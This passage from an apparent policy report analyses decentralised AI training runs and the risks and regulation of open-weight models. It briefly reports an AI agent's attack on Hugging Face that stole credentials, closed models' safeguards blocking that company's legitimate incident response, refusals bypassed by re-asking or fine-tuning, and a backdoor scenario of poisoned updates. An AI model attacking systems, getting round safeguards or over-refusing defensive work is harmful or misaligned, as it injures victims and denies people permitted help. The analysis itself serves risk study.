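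Splitting the model creates a new communication problem, because the intermediate results have to cross the internet for every piece of text. Pluralis restricts them to a form about 100 times smaller. The connections also delay the work less in bigger models, because doubling a model's width doubles the data that passes between participants but quadruples the calculation each of them does.

### The runs so far

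The table compares the main attempts to train a model from scratch over the internet. The computation figure for Pluralis-8B is the company's own. The others are based on a common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token of training text.

| Run | Weights | Training text | Operations | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² | 30 providers, up to 14 machines at once |
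| Psyche Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants only |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70, up to 20 at once |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | 330 machines, about 60 at once |

Prime Intellect and several partners trained INTELLECT-1 on machines on three continents. According to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), the machines trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then took between one and seven minutes to exchange their changes to the model in 8-bit form. The processors were busy 96% of the time when they were all in the United States, and 83% when they were spread across continents. The model was weak. Epoch AI estimated that it would score about 98 on Epoch's capability index, compared with 151.6 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

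Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-2, was only partly distributed. The company took an existing model of 32 billion weights and trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Volunteers' computers generated the answers, while "trusted centralized nodes" updated the weights (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). This division works well over the internet because volunteers can work at their own speed with a slightly outdated copy of the model. According to Epoch AI, generating answers took four times as much computing as the updates, so about 80% of the computing was distributed. But Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, a larger project, centrally.

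Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that the approach can produce a useful model. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) compared it with other models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Covenant-72B scored 67.1%. Meta's Llama 2 of similar size, trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and Consilience, which Nous Research trained on its Psyche network, scored 24.2%.

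Covenant AI ran these tests itself, on both its own model and its competitors', but it used the same procedure for all of them and published its model's weights. Its model did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. Llama 2 came out in 2023, so matching it in 2026 shows that decentralised training can work at this size, but not that it can compete with current models.

The claim that Covenant-72B needed only ordinary internet connections is harder to accept. Lidin and colleagues report that participants trained for 20 minutes and then took an average of 70 seconds to exchange updates, with no participant exceeding 110 megabits a second for uploads or 500 for downloads. With the compression they describe, each update is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at 110 megabits a second would take more than two minutes, and downloading 19 others at 500 megabits a second would take about ten minutes.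 At those speeds, the processors would have been busy about 60% of the time, not the 94.5% reported in the paper. The limits may have applied to each of a participant's eight processors instead of to the whole machine.

Pluralis-8B was smaller but came closer to training on ordinary people's computers. Most of the 330 outside machines that took part between 14 May and 23 June 2026 had gaming or workstation graphics cards, though about a fifth had a data-centre card. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Avraham and colleagues report that, per unit of computing power, the system processed about 63% as much text as a cluster of data-centre processors would, and that the model's training progress stayed close to that of a centralised comparison run. Of the 612 internet addresses that applied, 404 never got in, mostly because the run was full.

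### Claims that go further than the evidence

Many people who describe these projects sell tokens or hope to attract participants. In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Fair Observer, 2026), an advocate of decentralised training wrote that Pluralis had used "thousands" of graphics processors and that every major objection to the approach had been overcome. Pluralis itself counted 330 outside machines over 40 days, with about 60 connected at a time.

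When Covenant-72B attracted attention in March 2026, 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had trained a model with 107 billion weights eight months earlier, in collaboration with China Mobile. Its press release described the research as peer-reviewed, but the paper was on a website that publishes research without peer review. The company promised to train the model again and publish the new weights. Outsiders could then test the new version, but they could not confirm how good the original was or how independent the owners of its computers were. The number of weights is a poor measure of a training run, because a developer can train a very large model on very little text.

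### How far behind the frontier

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised training runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than training Grok 4, a frontier model from xAI. It also estimated that the network training Covenant-72B ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre.

The finished run appears to have been slower than that. In each round of about 21 minutes, an average of 16.9 participants processed about 200 million tokens, or about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Epoch AI may have counted the processors' theoretical capacity, or included machines whose work the run did not use. At the lower speed, the network would take about 47 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the usual American threshold for a frontier model. A frontier data centre could do it in four days, by Epoch AI's figures.

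The gap could narrow. Epoch AI found that computation in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. But that growth started from tiny experiments. From INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, computation rose about eightfold in 15 months, or roughly fivefold a year. At that rate the gap would not close, though two runs are too few to establish a trend.

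The largest data centres each hold less than 2% of the world's processors, so there are plenty elsewhere. The difficulty is persuading their owners to contribute. Epoch AI looked at two networks that had persuaded people to contribute computing equipment. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, ran fast enough at its peak to perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, comparable to the computation used to train the frontier models of 2023 and 2024. Bitcoin's network, which earns money for the equipment's owners, uses about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI processors could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

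Epoch AI concluded that decentralised runs could grow 50 to 5,000 times larger but probably wouldn't reach the frontier this decade. Such growth could still matter a good deal to people who rely on open weights. The largest Chinese model released by October 2026 is thought to have taken only about 40 times as much computation as Covenant-72B. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, a network at the lower end of Epoch AI's range could therefore train a model with that much computation, though it would also need good data and skilled engineers.

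### Spreading computers without spreading control

Distributed training means training one model on computers in several places, whoever owns them. It is decentralised only if the computers belong to many independent owners. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) makes a similar distinction between "organizational" training, such as Meta's Llama 3, and "community-driven" training, such as INTELLECT-1.

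Limits on electricity supply give the largest companies their own reason to train across several sites. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, supplying five gigawatts in one place in the United States is difficult, and finding smaller amounts in several counties or states is easier. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a ten-gigawatt run across a dozen linked sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to enlarge single sites first. A company that trained this way would still decide what the model learned and who could use it. If anything, the technique would let the richest companies train larger models than any single site allows.

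Training on computers with different owners doesn't guarantee that those owners share control. Pluralis let outsiders join its training run, but used its own software to choose which machines to admit and which part of the model each would hold. The company's machines also held the first and last parts of the model and did all the averaging. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized", although they hope later versions will need no central coordinator.

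Pluralis also doesn't intend its method to produce open weights in the usual sense. No participant has the whole model, and the company is developing ways to stop anyone from assembling it, so that contributors can share the income from its use. This could solve the serious problem of how to pay for the next open model. But a hospital could not download such a model, alter it or keep it after the network closed, so it would depend on the network much as it now depends on a closed developer.

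Covenant-72B's organisers used Bittensor, a network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency, TAO. After the training run, Covenant AI left Bittensor, and Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused the network of "decentralisation theatre". He said that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves had far more control than the public believed, and Covenant AI complained that it had lost payments and moderation rights. TAO fell by about 18%. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* notes that nobody had independently confirmed the allegations.

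People close to Steeves said that Bittensor would tie ownership of its projects more closely to tokens that holders agree not to sell for a time. This might make it harder for one founder to act alone, but it would favour whoever could afford the most tokens. If ten people held 60% of the tokens and voted together, they could outvote thousands of others, no matter how many computers the others supplied.

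### Catching cheats and paying participants

A company can trust the processors in its own data centre, but a network that pays strangers has to expect some to cheat. The easiest fraud is to claim payment without doing the work, for example by copying someone else's update. A participant could also try to damage the model.

In the Covenant-72B run, a program called a validator measured how much a participant's update improved the model's predictions on small samples of text, both text assigned to that participant and other text. An honest participant's update should help more with the assigned text, so a participant whose update helped more with other text received a negative score. The software also limited the size of each update to stop one participant from dominating the average. About 24 participants submitted work in a typical round, and the validator used the updates of about 17.

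INTELLECT-2 needed a different check because its volunteers sent answers instead of changes to the weights. Each volunteer's computer also sent a compact record of the model's internal calculations. A trusted machine could repeat enough of those calculations to check the record up to 100 times faster than the volunteer's computer produced the answer. Other checks caught volunteers who cut answers short to save computing or chose only easy problems.

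The organisers can check only a random sample of the work if the penalty for cheating is high enough. Suppose a participant saves $1 by faking a batch of work and the organisers check 5% of batches. Cheating loses money on average if the penalty is more than $20, since 0.05 × $20 = $1. But the organisers must be able to collect the penalty, usually from a deposit, and a large deposit keeps out poorer participants.

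These checks catch laziness better than sabotage. An attacker might submit an update that improved the model's predictions in general but also taught it to write insecure code whenever a particular phrase appeared. A test on ordinary text would probably miss this. Pluralis tried to prevent tampering by admitting only machines that ran an unmodified copy of its software and by identifying their owners, which gave the company more control. Until somebody finds a better defence, participants in a network will have to trust either strangers or whoever screens them.

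### Rules that need an identifiable developer

None of these runs came near the thresholds in the frontier laws. Covenant-72B used less than 0.5% of the 10²⁶ operations in the American measures and about 5% of the EU's 10²⁵. Even if adding participants did not reduce efficiency, a network would need about 2,900 participants like Covenant-72B's, with about 23,000 processors in total, to reach 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

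If a network did become that large, it could be unclear who had to comply. For example, 60 participants in ten countries could each contribute 2 × 10²⁴ operations to one model. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ would cross the American threshold, although no participant would cross it alone. Legislators could make whoever designs the run responsible, or whoever admits participants or publishes the weights. In the runs so far, a company has done most or all of this, so the law could apply to that company. A court could also have stopped the Pluralis-8B run by ordering the company to stop renewing the digital credentials that let outside machines take part.

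A network without a coordinator would be much harder to regulate. Revenue and spending thresholds work well for ordinary companies but could miss such a network entirely, because each participant pays for its own machines and the network may have no revenue. A government could use an emergency order like the FRONTIER Act's against participants within its borders, but the rest could continue without them because the software keeps working when participants leave.

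Regulators have also hoped to find large training runs by watching data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that large sites suit this purpose because they are easy to detect and belong to few companies. A rule that required reports only from large sites would miss 20 servers in 20 ordinary buildings. Epoch AI therefore thinks a government could use such rules to monitor the largest training runs, but not those small enough for a decentralised network to manage. As these networks grow, more models will escape this kind of monitoring.

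Open networks have to advertise for participants, however, so they are not secret. Pluralis posted its progress on a public website throughout the run. Officials could learn about such a project from the news long before it approached a threshold. A hidden network could recruit only people its organisers already trusted, which would probably keep it small.

A single company with many linked sites is much easier to regulate. If each of 12 sites performed 10²⁵ operations towards the same model, a rule that counted each site separately would miss a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Legislators can prevent this by writing the rule to cover all the computation that goes into a model, wherever it takes place, and requiring the company to report the total.

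## Whether the dangers of open release justify limits that can be enforced

Limits on open weights would reduce the control that hospitals, start-ups and researchers now have over AI, so a government needs evidence that open release does enough harm to justify the limits. Showing that an open model could help a criminal isn't enough, because the criminal might do just as well with a search engine or a closed model.

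### Marginal risk

A model's marginal risk is the harm that its release adds to what is already possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six questions for estimating this risk: what the threat is and who would carry it out, how much of it already exists, what defences people have, what evidence there is that open models make it worse, how easily defenders could adapt, and which assumptions the answer depends on.

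Suppose 100 people a year attempt some crime and two succeed using only the web. If an open model raised the success rate to 3%, one more would succeed each year. If criminals could already reach 2.8% by getting around a closed model's safeguards, the open model would add only 0.2 successes a year. But the open model might also encourage more people to try. With another 50 attempts a year, 3% of 150, or 4.5, would succeed.

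Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left some of the questions unanswered. Most of the 25 authors were academics, but a few worked for companies that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

They then assessed the marginal risk of two threats themselves. They judged it low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because hackers had used such tools for years and no criminals were known to have used an open model this way. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier to produce and had already hurt victims. Some of these models run on a phone, so a law covering only frontier models would not address this harm.

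Their answer on hacking is out of date, because open models have become much better at it. There is still little evidence on biological weapons.

### What a developer gives up

Once the weights are public, a developer can no longer recall the model or use the classifiers, monitoring and bans that closed developers rely on. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but AISI says that people who have the weights can often undo this easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal by asking again, without altering the model.

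*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that people can also weaken safeguards accidentally, through fine-tuning that looks harmless, without noticing. Licence terms don't help much either, since people allegedly used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

A closed model's safeguards can fail too, so the marginal risk of open release depends on how often they do. But the developer of a closed model can fix a failure for every user once it finds one, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

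### What open models can do to a network

Kimi K3 is far behind the leading closed models at hacking, but good enough to be worrying. In one of the joint tests that CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran with AISI, models had to write programs that exploit known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best closed models achieved this for 20 of 41 flaws on average, and K3 for none.

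K3 did better in AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company's network.

| Model | Average step reached | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 11 | – |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 17 | 1 |
| Best closed models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

One success in ten attempts is weak evidence about the true success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But an attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, seven would give a better than even chance of at least one success. A full run cost AISI about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 at advertised prices, so a criminal group could afford many attempts even if K3 cost several times as much.

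CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network used in the test had no defenders watching it, and the test did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. A real company might notice the first failed attack and block later ones.

The comparison with closed models probably understates K3's marginal risk. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but a criminal using the public versions would face those safeguards. K3 attempted every attack despite its own safeguards. A weaker model that doesn't refuse may be more useful to a criminal who can't get past a closed model's safeguards.

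### The laboratory trial

The best experiment on biological weapons found no clear benefit from AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the web. Over eight weeks, each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, working alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

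The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in learning manual techniques.

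The trial cannot rule out a substantial benefit, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis that combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps in the procedures.

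The trial is fairly relevant to open weights even though it tested closed models, because the developers had switched off the safety classifiers and participants met fewer obstacles than ordinary customers would. However, the models were from mid-2025. If open models lag behind closed ones by four to seven months in biology, as they do elsewhere, the best open models had caught up with those in the trial by early 2026 and have since passed them.

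Newer models may also be better at the parts of the work where participants failed. In the trial, models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong chemicals. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now exceed its expert baseline on open-ended biology and chemistry questions by up to 60%, and increasingly give useful help during laboratory work. No published trial seems to have tested whether novices succeed more often with a model from 2026.

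The trial did not cover people with some training, who might gain more because they can recognise a bad answer. It also gave every participant a working laboratory and the necessary materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. MacCarthy describes a researcher who asked an altered Chinese open-weight model how to start a pandemic and got an answer. The model did not refuse, but its answer may have been wrong or already available online.

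### Why software is easier to defend than people

An attacker needs to find only one flaw in a system, while its owner has to worry about all of them. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that defenders can also use AI to find flaws, and have better access to their own systems than attackers do. They can search the source code before releasing a program, watch for signs of an attack and use several layers of protection. Once they have a fix, they can copy it to every machine at almost no cost.

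Defenders therefore benefit greatly from extra time. Suppose a closed model reveals a flaw in 100,000 servers, and an open model that can exploit it appears six months later. If owners repair half of the remaining servers each month, only about 1,560 will still be vulnerable when criminals get the open model. If owners take six months to repair the first half, 50,000 will still be vulnerable.

Hospitals and small businesses are often among the slowest, so they would suffer most. The argument that defence wins also assumes, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, that defenders keep better access to the best tools and spend money on using them.

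Nobody can patch human immune systems the way they patch software. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer. AI could speed up vaccine design, but clinical trials and manufacturing would still take time. Governments can use a delay in open release to improve disease monitoring or to make companies that sell DNA check their orders, but these measures protect people less completely than a software update protects a server. The case for restricting an open model would therefore be stronger if it substantially helped people make biological weapons than if it were equally good at hacking.

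### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-known case of an open model helping defenders. The attacker got in through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and other credentials, and moved between the company's internal systems. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces a later timeline in which the company traced about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, roughly 160 an hour.

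Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that the safeguards on commercial providers' closed models blocked the company's requests for help with its investigation, so staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. They finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days, and kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone’s permission". His business depends on open models, but the incident supports him on this point. Hugging Face was more cautious in its disclosure, writing that the experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The company advised others to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

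GLM-5.2 helped the company understand the attack, but an attacker could also use a model that handles malicious code, so the incident does not show that open models help defenders more than attackers. It does not count against open weights either, because closed models carried out the attack, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged, and keeping their weights private did not prevent it.

The case is also weak evidence against limits on more capable models. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the frontier but still capable enough for the work, so a rule that blocked only models able to complete a whole network attack would probably have left it available. Developers of closed models could also approve security staff in advance to use less restricted models, although Hugging Face would then have had to send its data outside the company.

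### Whether limits would stop only the law-abiding

Many people think a ban on dangerous open models would fail because weights spread too quickly. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who wrote that weights circulate worldwide within minutes, so an American ban would stop honest companies and researchers while criminals abroad downloaded the files. MacCarthy compares this to the claim that gun laws disarm only people who obey them. He replies that many countries' gun laws have made people safer, and that governments also ban copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images knowing that some people will break the law.

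He argues that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face, or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law can reach all these companies. A ban would drive a dangerous model underground, where it would be harder to find and much less attractive to ordinary users.

MacCarthy's argument is strongest for the largest models, which are also the most capable. Kimi K3's files take about 35 hours to download at 100 megabits a second, and few criminals own the specialised processors needed to run it, so most would need a host. A typical small model takes about five minutes to download and needs no host.

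That advantage fades as developers fit the same ability into smaller models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models that can run on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the leading models. This suggests that controlling hosts would restrict access to a given level of ability for about a year. It would do little against a foreign intelligence service, which has its own computers.

MacCarthy's argument about safeguards is less convincing. He says that safeguards can also be removed from closed models, for example by fine-tuning, so the risk of removal is no reason to exempt open models from safety rules. But a closed developer can inspect fine-tuning requests and refuse them. His argument about accidents is stronger, because testing a model as released would help to prevent accidents even if criminals later altered their copies.

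### Whether the lag is protection enough

Closed models are some months ahead of open ones. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks this lag already gives society some protection, because if a dangerous ability appears in closed models first, their developers and governments have about six months to warn people and prepare. AISI also describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

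Alexander would not spend political effort on banning open weights in advance. He expects governments to act as soon as criminals use an open model to do serious damage, and thinks hacking will cause costly but limited harm before that happens. He similarly argues that the first successful bioterrorist attacks should be small, because most attacks so far have killed nobody and AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective.

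Alexander admits that biological attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. If AI doubled an attacker's effectiveness every four months, it would take nine doublings, or three years, to go from making attackers about twice as effective to about a thousand times as effective. If someone attempted an attack once every five years on average, the chance of at least one attempt in those three years would be 1 − e^(−3/5), or about 45%. He expects attempts to become more frequent as AI makes them easier, which would raise this chance but also mean more attacks.

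A ban after the first disaster would also leave copies of the model that caused it in circulation. This may be tolerable for hacking, because companies can repair the flaws the model exploits. The problem is much more serious for biology, where the same copies could help the next attacker.

### What each limit would cost competitors

A **ban on business use** of Chinese open models would do little about crime, since criminals would ignore it. It could protect companies from hidden flaws in the models, but it would also take away the cheapest alternative to Anthropic and OpenAI. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes David Sacks as saying that the leading closed developers want the government to "eliminate their open source competition". Whatever their motives, they would gain from such a ban. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the United States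 had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts trade with foreign companies, and was relying partly on bans on government purchases. Those bans affect far fewer customers than a ban on business use would.

The cost of duties on hosts would depend on what hosts had to check. Site operators who already know which models they offer can easily take down a few named ones. A cloud company that rents out machines often doesn't know what its customers run on them, and would have to inspect private work to find out. Large cloud companies could afford to check customers more easily than small ones, so a broad duty could strengthen the three companies that already control most capacity.

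The United States is already moving towards duties of this kind for chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a rule issued on 15 November that restricts how data-centre operators, including some abroad, let foreign companies use advanced chips. When the law firm wrote, the rule had not taken effect, and the firm questioned whether existing law allows it. The rule does not cover model weights, but it would give officials experience of regulating AI through data-centre operators.

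Export controls are poorly suited to open weights because both foreigners and citizens can download them. Just Security warns that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a model, which would end open access but do little about domestic misuse. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points.

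China's draft export controls illustrate how limits on open release could affect competition. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that the restrictions would not cover access to AI services over the internet. A foreign customer might therefore be able to rent a new Chinese model but not download it, and so could not alter it or keep it. Companies already face some of the burden. According to ChinaTalk, they have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, although the government has not yet decided which ones to license.

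**Testing before release** would address the danger more directly, provided that examiners tested the model without its safeguards. MacCarthy would require both open and closed models to pass before entering the American market. The current federal review excludes open models. Testing need not be slow. Moonshot offered K3 as a service 11 days before publishing its weights, and AISI and CAISI released their first results four days before the weights came out. Those tests covered only part of what the institutes would normally examine, and neither institute could stop the release.

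How much a safety test harmed competition would depend on what happened after an uncertain result. Özcan and colleagues would allow open release only when there was credible evidence that the developer could manage the risks. This would be safer, but it would favour companies that can pay for more evidence. A test that blocked only models with a clearly dangerous ability would do little more than briefly delay most open developers. Writing about US law, Vagle (2026) says in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

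Examiners would also need to choose the right baseline. If they compared each open model only with the last one, they could miss many small increases in risk adding up to a large one. Ten releases that each made attacks 20% more likely to succeed would together make success about six times as likely. Also comparing each new model with those available on a fixed earlier date would reveal the total increase.

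**Delayed release** would give defenders time with the hosted version before criminals got the weights. A flat six-month delay would leave open models 10 to 13 months behind closed ones, up from four to seven months now. A less restrictive rule would let a developer publish a model once any hosted model of similar ability had been available for six months. A model that had taken five months to match its closed rival would wait only one more month, and one that had taken seven would not wait. But a short delay would give little protection against a biological danger that nobody could fix in that time.

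| Limit | Danger it could reduce | How people could avoid it | Cost to competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on business use of Chinese models | Hidden flaws in models that businesses use | Criminals would ignore it | High, because it removes cheap alternatives |
| Duty on hosts to remove models that fail a test | Misuse of very large models | Private machines and foreign hosts | Low for a short list, high if hosts must inspect all customers |
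| Export controls on weights | Foreign misuse of future models | Models from other countries | High, because they end public downloads |
| Testing before release | Severe misuse and some accidents | Release in another country | Low for models that pass quickly, high for those that fail |
| Delayed release | Hacking that exploits repairable flaws | Release in another country | Low if tied to hosted models, high if every model must wait |

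For hacking, a short delay tied to hosted models would probably give the most protection relative to its burden, as long as companies used the time to repair their systems. For biological weapons, examiners would need the power to stop a release, and hosts would need to be required to remove any model that failed. An open developer whose model failed could still sell it as a service with safeguards. Customers could no longer choose to run the model themselves, but developers would still compete on price.

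Both approaches depend heavily on China, whose companies publish most of the best open models and could release them from sites that American law does not reach. MacCarthy thinks the two governments could agree on narrow dangers such as biological weapons, because they already cooperate against online child abuse and scams. He adds that the United States would have more leverage if it made testing a condition of selling in its market.
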